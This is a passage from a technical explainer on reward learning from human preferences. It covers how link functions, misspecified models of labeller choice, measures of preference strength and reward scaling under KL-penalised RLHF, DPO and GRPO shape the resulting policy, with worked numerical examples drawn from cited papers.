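| Gaussian | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.225 | 99.87% |
| Cauchy | 1.00 | 31.8 | 0.030 | 99.03% |

Under the logistic link, the utility gap that produces a 99% preference rate is 4.2 times the gap that produces a 75% rate, compared with 3.4 times under the Gaussian link. The ratio is larger under the logistic link because its curve approaches 100% more slowly.

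The choice of link determines whether a policy that always outputs B is better than one that outputs A 21% of the time and C otherwise. On the rescaled utilities, the mixed policy averages 0.21. It beats B under the logistic link, where B has utility 0.193, and loses under the Gaussian link, where B has utility 0.225. Both links fit the two observed percentages exactly, but the better policy differs between them whenever the mixed policy's chance of A is between 19.3% and 22.5%. Under the Cauchy link, a 4% chance of A would be enough to beat B.

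Direct comparisons of A and C could separate the links, but the predicted win rates differ only slightly. In 3,000 such comparisons, C would win about 10 times under the logistic link and about 4 times under the Gaussian link. A test that usually distinguishes the links needs roughly 4,000 labels for this pair, even if we know the other two win rates exactly, and RLHF datasets usually have one label per pair. We would also need many labels for A and B, because if A's true win rate over B were 97.9% instead of 99%, the Gaussian link would also predict 99.66% for A over C.

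Choosing outputs that are closer together doesn't reduce the number of labels the test needs. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, one link predicts that A beats C 90% of the time and the other predicts 91%. Telling these predictions apart also takes about 4,000 labels. Both links put B exactly halfway between A and C, despite their different predictions. They give different spacings only when the gaps are unequal.

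If we assume only that a larger gap produces a higher win rate, the original two percentages imply that B is closer to C than to A, so B's utility could be anything between 0 and 0.5. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order, if we can access it only through pairwise comparisons. The paper therefore measures a reward model's quality by how well it reproduces win rates rather than by how close its scores are to true ones. It also notes that the data needed to fit Bradley–Terry scores grows exponentially with the largest reward. Large gaps take many comparisons to measure because upsets are rare.

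### Recovering the spacing without a known link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that comparisons can identify the spacing between rewards without a known link function if the outputs are varied enough. The doubt about a true numerical reward may therefore be too strong.

To see how, suppose we find an output D such that people choose A over D exactly as often as they choose D over C. Whatever the link is, equal win rates mean equal gaps in utility, so D's utility is 0.5. In the same way, we can look for a second output halfway between D and C, at 0.25, and then for three more at 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875. If people usually choose B over the fifth output, the logistic value of 0.193 is too low. If they usually choose the fifth output over B, the Gaussian value of 0.225 is too high.

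Kallus's proof is more general. Suppose two sets of utilities fit the same win rates, each with its own link. Some increasing function m must then convert the gaps in one set into the gaps in the other. If A is above B by x and B is above C by y, then A is above C by x + y, so m(x + y) must equal m(x) + m(y). If the data contain such triples for a wide enough range of gaps, m must multiply every gap by the same constant. The two sets of utilities then differ only in their unit and in a constant added for each prompt.

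This result assumes that a single curve applies everywhere, rather than assuming a particular curve, so errors must not depend on the prompt or the outputs. If people are more erratic about poems than about sums, or better at noticing spelling mistakes than factual ones, equal win rates no longer imply equal utility gaps. The halving procedure would also need many labels for each pair and outputs with just the right utilities. Asking people how strongly they prefer an output, or having them choose between gambles, would test the spacing of utilities more directly.

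### When the model of human choice is wrong

Real labellers don't follow any of these curves exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the label a person gives, which reflects only what they paid attention to, from the judgement they would make after taking in everything relevant. The usual logistic fit assumes that the labels follow that judgement.

Inattention can have a large effect even when it is rare. In the earlier example, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats B 99% of the time. If labellers click at random in 2% of comparisons, half of those clicks favour B over A, which accounts for all of B's wins over A. Attentive labellers therefore always choose A, and the comparisons set no upper limit on how far A's utility is above B's. On the scale from C at 0 to A at 1, B's utility could be arbitrarily close to 0, whereas the ordinary logistic fit puts it at 0.193.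 If only 1% of clicks are random, B's utility is 0.174.

The same 2% of random clicks hardly affects the comparison between B and C. Attentive labellers choose B 75.5% of the time, and the estimated gap rises from 1.10 to 1.13. A small mistake in the model of human choice therefore has mostly harmless effects on the estimate when win rates are moderate, but can distort it greatly when people almost always agree. This matters for RLHF because the pairs people almost always agree on include those where one answer is clearly dangerous or wrong.

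Any model in which the win rate depends smoothly on the gap in utility can predict how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that this prediction can change any number of times as fast as one of those rates, even a thousand. This can happen when the rate is near 0% or 100%. There the link function, which converts utility gaps into win rates, is almost flat, so a tiny change in the win rate corresponds to a large change in utility.

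In the paper's example, A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C only 2% of the time. Two trained models each miss the first figure by about 1%. One learns 98.01% and predicts that A beats C half the time, while the other learns 99.99% and predicts that A beats C 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). Developers who check only the pairs in the data would see hardly any difference between the two models.

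Other theorems about wrong models of human behaviour concern demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model of behaviour doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, a coincidence the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

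They also give a condition that rules it out, called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

so a better model of people always tightens the limit on the error. In tests on simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, using both simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

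The same condition applies to a logistic comparison, where the curvature at a win rate of p is p(1 − p). This is 0.19 at 75% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the limit on the error is about 19 times looser at 99%. The guarantee is weakest for near-certain choices, as in the example with random clicks.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared error without changing which policies are better, while two tiny rewards can differ very little and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. Under any continuous model of behaviour, two rewards almost as far apart as possible on this measure can produce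 almost identical behaviour.

When people are nearly indifferent between two answers, a small bias could reverse the preference inferred from their choices. Someone who leans slightly towards A might choose it 50.5% of the time, while someone who leans slightly towards B might choose A 49.5% of the time. A slight habit of picking whichever answer appears first could outweigh that difference, unless each answer appears first equally often. The reversal can matter even when choices are almost evenly split. Inferred utilities are measured relative to the noise in a person's choices, so an even split can come from people failing to notice an important difference, such as a wrong dose in a long medical answer, as well as from little being at stake.

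Some mistakes are harmless by this measure. Skalse and Abate report that if one β applies to everyone and every prompt, a wrong value of β never changes the order of policies, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. By contrast, an arbitrarily small mistake about how strongly people discount the future can lead to a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This matters less for language models because many RLHF methods treat each prompt and answer as a single decision with no future to discount. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, unlike a model that assumes perfect choice, which is robust to none.

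Simulations by Chan and colleagues give some idea of how severe the problems described by the theorems can be. When they modelled systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than their initial guess before seeing any data. Modelling the right kind of bias did better than this, even when its strength was only roughly right. Learning the bias from the same data is harder. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that preferring the simplest joint explanation isn't enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one dataset. Some knowledge of how people err therefore has to come from outside the comparisons.

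## When strength of preference matters and how to measure it

If a policy could give its best answer to every prompt, and nothing depended on chance, developers would need only the order of people's preferences. The strength of those preferences matters when a choice involves risk, or when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another. Even error-free comparisons may not determine the right choice in these cases, and noisy comparisons determine it only under assumptions about how people err. Researchers have therefore tried to measure strength from offers of money, response times, agreement between labellers, and choices between gambles.

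### A safe action or a risky one

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A system can take a safe action, which always earns 0, or a risky one, which has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if the win is 11, because it then earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the win is 9, because the average falls to −0.5.

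Suppose labellers see only what happened and always choose the outcome with the higher reward. They prefer the win to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which action is better.

Errors can help here if their rates depend only on the gap in utility. A win of 11 then beats the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome beats the loss, and a win of 9 does so less often. We only need to see which rate is higher, so we don't need to know the link function. But the difference can be small. Under the logistic curve with a β of 0.1, a win of 11 beats the safe outcome 75.0% of the time, and the safe outcome beats the loss 73.1% of the time. A test that usually detects this difference needs about 8,000 labels for each pair.

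Knox and colleagues propose a different account of what labellers judge. The usual model assumes that they compare the sums of the rewards in the two pieces of behaviour. The alternative assumes that they compare regret, which for a single step is

regret = expected return of the best action − expected return of the action taken

if the system acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a longer piece of behaviour is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring piece A to piece B is σ(regret of B − regret of A).

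| | Win is 11 | Win is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Regret of the risky action, whether it wins or loses | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regret of the safe action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labellers tend to prefer | Risky, even after a loss | Safe, even to a win |

The two cases now produce different comparisons. The researchers prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons contain errors. Behaviour has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked behaviour shows which actions are optimal.

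This leads to the right decision without measuring strength of preference. Labellers who never err would make the same choices whether a win was worth 11 or 1,000. They have already weighed the risk, so the system learns only which action they chose. If the chance of winning later fell to 40%, the risky action would still be right for a win of 1,000 but wrong for a win of 11.

The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions, which takes expertise, and that they favour a good decision even when it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling screen can influence which of the two they judge.

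To test the model on people, the researchers asked 50 participants who had learned the rules to compare short drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and slightly negative for most moves. The participants gave 1,812 preferences. On held-out choices, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model did better because it also counts whether the van ends up in a better position than it started in, so the experiment is good evidence that people look ahead. It didn't test whether they excuse bad luck, because nothing in the task was random.

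For language models, the change often makes no difference. The two preference models agree when both pieces of behaviour start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, as with two complete answers to one prompt. But chance is involved when a language model guesses. A labeller who compares "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "I'm not sure" can't tell whether the name was a lucky guess. To judge the decision to guess, the labeller would need to know how often such guesses are right.

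### Trading one prompt against another

One network answers every prompt, and the KL penalty limits how far it can move from the reference policy, so training may improve some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that learns only the order of answers within each prompt can always find the best available policy.

Their proof needs just two policies and two prompts. Suppose the first policy gives the better answer to a first-aid question, the second writes the better wedding speech, and no other policy is available. Two people agree about which answer is better for each prompt, but they value the improvements differently:

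| | Gain from the better first-aid answer | Gain from the better speech | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 1 | First |
| Second person | 1 | 10 | Second |

If neither person makes mistakes, they produce identical comparisons. Any training method will therefore choose the same policy for both, which is wrong for one of them, and more labels won't help. Whitfill and Slocum assume there is only one set of preferences to satisfy, the developer's, so the problem comes from not being able to tell from the comparisons which of the two sets it is, rather than from averaging the two people.

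Counting wins can favor a much worse model when some preferences are far stronger than others. In the paper's example, one model avoids a medical error, a gain of 100, while another does better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but its total is 99.6 lower.

The theorem depends on which policies are available. If a third policy gave the better answer to both prompts, both people would prefer it, and their preference order would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run as evidence that real training involves trade-offs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is consistent with trade-offs, though the loss on an example can also rise because its label is wrong or the network is overfitting.

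The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If we showed the two people both answers from each policy and asked which policy they preferred, they would disagree, even though each would still be giving only an order. The theorem is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often choosing by order alone gives the wrong policy, or how much utility is lost when it does.

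### Whether noisy choices escape the proof

The proof assumes that each label records the preference without error. If errors instead follow the logistic curve with a β of 0.1, the first person chooses the better first-aid answer 73% of the time and the better speech 52% of the time. These rates are swapped for the second person. Their comparisons now differ, so with enough labels the Bradley–Terry model can find the right policy for each.

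Scores on different prompts don't need a common zero to rank policies. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one equals the other times a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. The proof therefore doesn't rule out learning this ranking from noisy comparisons if β is the same for every prompt.

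If β can vary between prompts, the proof works again. Suppose the first person has a β of 0.1 on first aid and 1 on speeches, while the second has a β of 1 on first aid and 0.1 on speeches. The product of β and the gain is then 1 in all four cases, so both people choose the better answer 73% of the time on both prompts, even though they prefer opposite policies.

Whitfill and Slocum object to using Bradley–Terry scores for these trade-offs because win rates can reflect how obvious a difference is more than how much it matters, and because most pairs have only one label. A reward model partly makes up for the lack of labels by learning from similar pairs, but this requires β to be similar across those pairs too.

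They also argue that strengths measured in money should follow a logistic distribution if the Bradley–Terry model is right, and the strengths they collected don't. This argument is weaker because the model describes how judgements of a single pair would vary if people repeated them, whereas how strengths vary across pairs depends on which pairs the developers chose.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

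Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for their willingness to pay. The labeller picks the better response and enters the most they would spend to get it instead of the other one. In a variant, the labeller assigns a value of 1 to a reference improvement and rates other improvements relative to it.

To fit the scores, they replace the logistic loss with a squared error for each pair:

(score of the better response − score of the worse response − amount offered)²

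If the first person in the example offers $10 for the better first-aid answer and $1 for the better speech, the fitted score gaps are 10 and 1. A version of DPO also fits the gaps between DPO scores to the amounts offered. Under the paper's assumptions about money, and with enough data, optimising the fitted scores finds the best available policy.

Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. After rescaling, one labeller's offer was 6.34 for a proper answer about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while another offer was 0.13 for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family". On a small shared set, the labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

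The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which policy they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The labeller was indifferent in 12 of these, so both methods counted as correct, and training on amounts was right in 32 of the other 36. Strength clearly helped, although order alone was usually enough to identify the preferred policy. The same labellers gave the amounts and the overall preferences, so some may have decided which policy they preferred by adding up the amounts.

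In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the exact differences in reward led to a 50% higher average reward than training it only on which response had the higher reward. This is probably close to the largest gain that information about strength of preference could bring, since real labellers can't report exact differences.

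The third experiment, which used the human amounts, is less convincing. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the better response 51.6% of the time and the DPO model 51.1%, both close to chance. With pairs weighted by the amount offered, the models scored 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the DPO model did better, 66.7% to 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that using amounts shifts training towards the improvements that matter more. But the results change a lot with the KL weight λ, which was 0.1 in these runs. At 0.01 the unweighted scores were 65% and 50%, and at 0.25 both methods scored 34%, well below chance.

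This method replaces an assumption about errors with several about money. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller however much they have already spent. For the fitted scores to rank gambles too, the labeller must also be risk-neutral over money. This is reasonable when a few dollars are at stake, but less so when the advice being judged could prevent a serious injury.

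The labellers also paid nothing, so the amounts they stated have to match what they would really pay. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would be harmless because all the gaps would grow in proportion, but if labellers exaggerated more on medical questions than on questions of style, the trade-off between the two would be distorted.

Pooling the amounts labellers offer assumes that a given sum represents the same utility for everyone, but a richer labeller may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, arguing that multiplying a utility by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. This is true for one person, but using a different constant for each labeller changes the pooled result. Each labeller also judged different training pairs, so the rescaling inflates the amounts of anyone who received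 pairs with little at stake.

### Speed and agreement as signs of strength

People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, and labelling software can record response times without asking people anything extra. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes the drift-diffusion model as the dominant account of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The running total drifts towards the better option at a speed set by the difference in their utilities, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary.

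*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at ½ and −½ and makes the average drift per unit of time equal to the reward gap. The probability of choosing A over B is then σ(gap), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The total's average final value must also equal the drift times the average time, so

reward gap = ½ × (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average response time

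| Reward gap | Chooses the better option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.228 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 0.107 |
| 9.21 | 99.99% | 0.054 |

Doubling the gap from 4.60 to 9.21 barely changes the choices but halves the response time. Response times are therefore most useful where people almost always agree, because win rates are least informative about strength there. The paper also proves that a model given only a new person's binary choices as examples can't adapt to every possible reward, and that response times remove this obstacle if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

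The formula assumes that labellers spend all of the recorded time deciding, but they also have to read two answers, which may take much longer. If we add a reading time of 1 to the first two rows, the formula gives gaps of 0.20 and 0.44, so the second gap is 2.2 times the first when it should be 4.2 times. Extended versions of the model include a separate term for such delays, but that term would have to be accurate for long texts.

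The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times, and only within a group where times are comparable, such as one labeller's comparisons. Within that group, it assumes that a faster choice means a larger utility gap. This is enough to distinguish the two users who rank the right name, "I'm not sure" and the wrong name in the same order. The original user has a larger gap between the right name and "I'm not sure" than between "I'm not sure" and the wrong name, while the reverse is true for the cautious user.

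ResponseRank scores each comparison as the chosen output's utility minus the rejected output's. To fit these scores, it ranks the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and places an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, gives the ranking's probability. The model fills the places from the top, picking each item from those left with probability proportional to e^score.

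Suppose the faster choice has a gap of 1.7 and the slower one a gap of 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42

If we swap the gaps, the probability falls to 0.17, so fitting the model tends to give the faster choice the larger gap. The ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood is 0.53 either way. A group with one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include data without response times.

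Kaufmann and colleagues simulated groups of comparisons made at very different speeds. The table shows the correlation between true and fitted utility gaps after training on 50 comparisons:

| Simulated choices | Bradley–Terry, no times | ResponseRank | All groups ranked together | Times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Logistic errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
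| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Response times helped when the method compared them within groups, but ranking everyone's times together worked worse than ignoring them. Assuming that speed tracks utility equally for everyone can therefore be worse than not measuring strength of preference at all.

The researchers also tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements per pair. Response time didn't help, possibly because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Workers' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and a model trained with this signal matched the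 ordinary model's final accuracy using about 30% fewer pairs.

Agreement is the signal closest to what the Bradley–Terry model already uses. When all four workers agree on a pair, the observed win rate is higher than when they split three to one, and ResponseRank treats the higher rate as a larger gap. It therefore keeps the assumption that people agree more when the difference matters more to them, although they may split because they feel strongly in opposite directions. RewardBench 2 tests only whether the better response scores higher, so the gain doesn't show that the fitted gaps are closer to the true ones.

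Ranking comparisons by strength of preference could still help with trade-offs between prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if labellers only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing utilities across the two. Ranking a labeller's choice between poems against their choice between programs would provide some basis, as long as speed reflects strength of preference in the same way for both.

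### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles measure the kind of utility that averaging requires. If users make no mistakes, the original user switches from "I'm not sure" to a model that guesses the president once the model's chance of being right exceeds 40%, and the cautious user switches at 63%. Errors make choices near these thresholds less consistent, but they don't move the thresholds if they are equally likely in either direction, because an indifferent user then picks each option half the time, whatever the link function. At other probabilities, how often a user picks each option depends on the link function. With logistic errors and a β of 2, when the model is right half the time, the original user chooses it in 55% of cases and the cautious user in 43%.

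Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, show how to fit a whole utility curve to such choices. They apply the Bradley–Terry model, with its Gumbel errors, to the expected utilities of gambles. The probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B is then

σ(β × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B))

An expected utility is a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities, so the fit resembles ordinary logistic regression. As with comparisons of sure outcomes, the choices determine only β times the utility. Chen and Liu separate the two by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. They also require utility to rise with money and each extra dollar to add no more utility than the one before, which rules out risk-seeking.

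The method was tested on a simulated person choosing between gambles with prizes of up to $100,000. One question offered a choice between a gamble with a 40% chance of $88,200 and a 35% chance of $36,000, and another with a 5% chance of $52,800. The simulated person's β was only 0.1, so they would choose $100,000 over nothing just 52.5% of the time. Real people are much more consistent. Chen and Liu cite evidence that their consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%.

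With so much noise, the fit needed many questions. With 200 possible amounts of money, the largest error in β times the utility fell from 0.41 after 200 questions to 0.15 after 1,000. The true values run only from 0 to 0.1, so even the smaller error exceeds that whole range, though part of it may come from β rather than the shape of the curve. In tests with 50 amounts, the error kept shrinking up to 5,000 questions. With β fixed at ten times or a tenth of its true value, more questions hardly reduced the error. Assuming the person avoids risk reduced the number of questions needed, as did choosing gambles that combined the amounts in more varied ways.

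These results would be hard to apply to text. The number of questions has to grow faster than the number of outcomes, and every new output is a new outcome. A developer would have to use the features of outputs to share information between them, as reward models do. The assumption about extra dollars also has no obvious equivalent for text, because answers don't fall on a scale the way amounts of money do.

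Measuring strength of preference with gambles doesn't require an assumption about how errors vary with utility, but it does assume that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory prescribes, which Allais's respondents did not do. The method also assumes that errors are no larger for complicated gambles than for simple ones, which Chen and Liu acknowledge may be false.

Gambles could also measure trade-offs between prompts without using money. We could ask whether someone would rather have the better first-aid answer in one conversation out of five or the better wedding speech every time. The person who gains 10 from the first-aid answer and 1 from the speech would choose the first-aid answer, which is worth 2 on average. They would be indifferent at one conversation in ten, which gives the ratio of the two gains. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as future work, but it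 is unclear how reliably labellers could answer such questions about text.

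## What the reward's scale does in policy optimisation

The KL-penalised objective subtracts a divergence from the reward, so the size of the gaps between rewards affects how far training moves the policy. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty. A scale shared by all prompts does little harm because developers can offset it by changing the KL weight λ, but they can't offset a scale that varies between prompts this way.

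### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, write p(y) for the policy's probability of output y, ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

sum over y of p(y) × [r(y) − λ log(p(y) / ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals λ log e^(r(y)/λ), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−λ × sum over y of p(y) × log( p(y) / (ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ)) )

The numbers ref(y) e^(r(y)/λ) would form a policy if they added up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

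p*(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

The objective then becomes

λ log Z − λ × KL(p ‖ p*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so the best policy is p*. DPO starts from the formula for p*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same solution.

In the South Africa example with λ = 1, Z is 2.74, so the best policy reaches an objective of log 2.74, or 1.01. This policy names Ramaphosa 82% of the time. The policy that names him 70% of the time reaches a slightly lower objective of 0.97.

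Dividing p*(A) by p*(B) removes Z:

odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

This formula describes a policy that can set its probabilities separately for each prompt and has finished training. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, and developers usually stop training early.

### One scale for every prompt

The formula contains only differences in reward, so a constant added to every output's reward for a prompt cancels. Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c. If a developer chooses λ so that the trained policy has a particular KL divergence from the reference policy, c does not affect the trained policy.

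Tuning λ also compensates for the unknown choice sharpness β. The exponent is the utility gap times β/λ, so a developer can try several values of λ and keep the policy that people like best. But a value of λ that worked with one reward model may be far too small or too large for another whose scores are more or less spread out.

When the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability and λ is 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring one as often as the fitted model predicts labellers will. Halving λ squares the odds. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, report a default λ of 0.04 in TRL, a training library from the company Hugging Face, which raises the odds to the 25th power. If labellers prefer one output 52.5% of the time, the score gap is 0.1, and the best policy at that λ picks that output 92% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026),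 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a weak penalty can magnify errors that looked minor when the reward model was fitted.

### A different scale on each prompt

Suppose that a better answer to a first-aid question and a better wedding speech are worth the same to users, a utility gap of 1 each. Labellers judge the first-aid answers consistently, with a β of 3, but judge speeches erratically, with a β of 0.5. The score gaps are then 3 and 0.5. With λ at 1 and a reference policy that gives each output half the time, the results are:

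| | First-aid question | Wedding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 1 | 1 |
| Score gap | 3 | 0.5 |
| Labellers choose the better output | 95% | 62% |
| Training multiplies its odds by | 20 | 1.65 |
| Trained policy produces it | 95% | 62% |

Training changes the first-aid answer much more than the speech, although both matter equally. On average, the policy produces the better output 79% of the time. If training divided the same total KL evenly between the two prompts, the policy would produce the better output 85% of the time on both.

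No single λ fixes this. Cutting λ to 1/6 would bring the speech up to 95%, but it would multiply the odds of the better first-aid answer by about 66 million. The policy would then be nearly certain to reproduce any mistake the reward model makes on clear-cut prompts. The same problem arises when a developer adds up the utilities of people whose scales differ.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tries to estimate the missing scale from labels that record how strongly each labeller preferred the chosen response. It converts each strength into a margin, the number of reward units by which the chosen response should beat the other. It then subtracts the margin from the reward gap between the two responses and divides the result by a noise scale for the prompt.

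They prove when known margins can determine the scale, assuming we already know the difference in rewards minus the margin, divided by the scale, for each pair. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they match the differences between the values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so a change in the rewards can offset any change in the scale. If all three margins are 1, no set of values has those differences. Adding the results for the first two pairs and subtracting the third then cancels the rewards and leaves −1 divided by the scale, which determines the scale.

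A single pair of responses cannot determine the scale, and most prompts in the data have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. One version of the method, which also corrects for response length, beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. These gains don't show that the network found the right scales, because the method also added margins and the length correction. The researchers acknowledge that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies used to estimate it. They also limit the scale to between 1/2 and 2, a range too narrow to fully correct the sixfold difference in the example.

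### Centring, whitening and GRPO

Developers often normalise rewards during training to keep the updates stable. One way is centring, which subtracts an average from the rewards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes centring as a way to fix the constant that comparisons leave free. Centring makes the updates less noisy, and it doesn't change the best policy because the constant cancels.

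Whitening also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. When developers calculate the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts, they divide every reward in the batch by the same number. The gap on the first-aid question is therefore still six times the gap on the speech, and the division has the same effect as changing λ.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead normalises each prompt separately. It samples a group of outputs from the current policy, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

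advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If half of a group's first-aid answers score 3 and half score 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 1.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If half of a group's speeches score 0.5 and half score 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, and the advantages are again 1 and −1.

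The division therefore removes the uneven scale in the example, but it would do so whatever the cause. If the first-aid answer were worth ten times as much as the speech and labellers were equally consistent about both, the difference in score gaps would reflect a real difference in value, and GRPO would still remove it. In effect, the method assumes that the policy's current outputs differ equally in value on every prompt.

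Vojnovic and Yun work out which policies GRPO settles on. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ has the same effect as changing the KL weight to λσ. As the policy concentrates on one output, σ shrinks and so does the penalty. They also find that GRPO's usual penalty acts like the KL divergence in the reverse direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), so the exponential formula no longer applies. For two possible outputs, the probability p of the higher-scoring one satisfies

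p − √(p(1 − p)) / λ = reference probability

The probability p no longer depends on the score gap. With λ at 1 and an even reference policy, p is 85% for both the first-aid answer and the speech. With λ at 0.04, p is at least 99.8%, as long as the reference policy gave that output some probability, however small. A split of 52.5% to 47.5% among labellers would thus make the policy almost certain to produce the output that the majority preferred.

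Groups of two lose even more information, because the advantages are always 1 and −1. Training therefore uses only which output scored higher, not the spacing that the reward model inferred from people's errors. Vojnovic and Yun recover the standard RLHF objective when they remove the division and use the KL penalty in its ordinary direction.

### What the division does to right-or-wrong rewards

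Developers mostly use GRPO with automatic checks that give a reward of 1 or 0. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability s, the standard deviation of its reward is √(s(1 − s)). Without division by this standard deviation, training raises the average of s over the prompts. With it, each prompt's gradient is the gradient of s divided by √(s(1 − s)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √s. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √s instead of the average of s.

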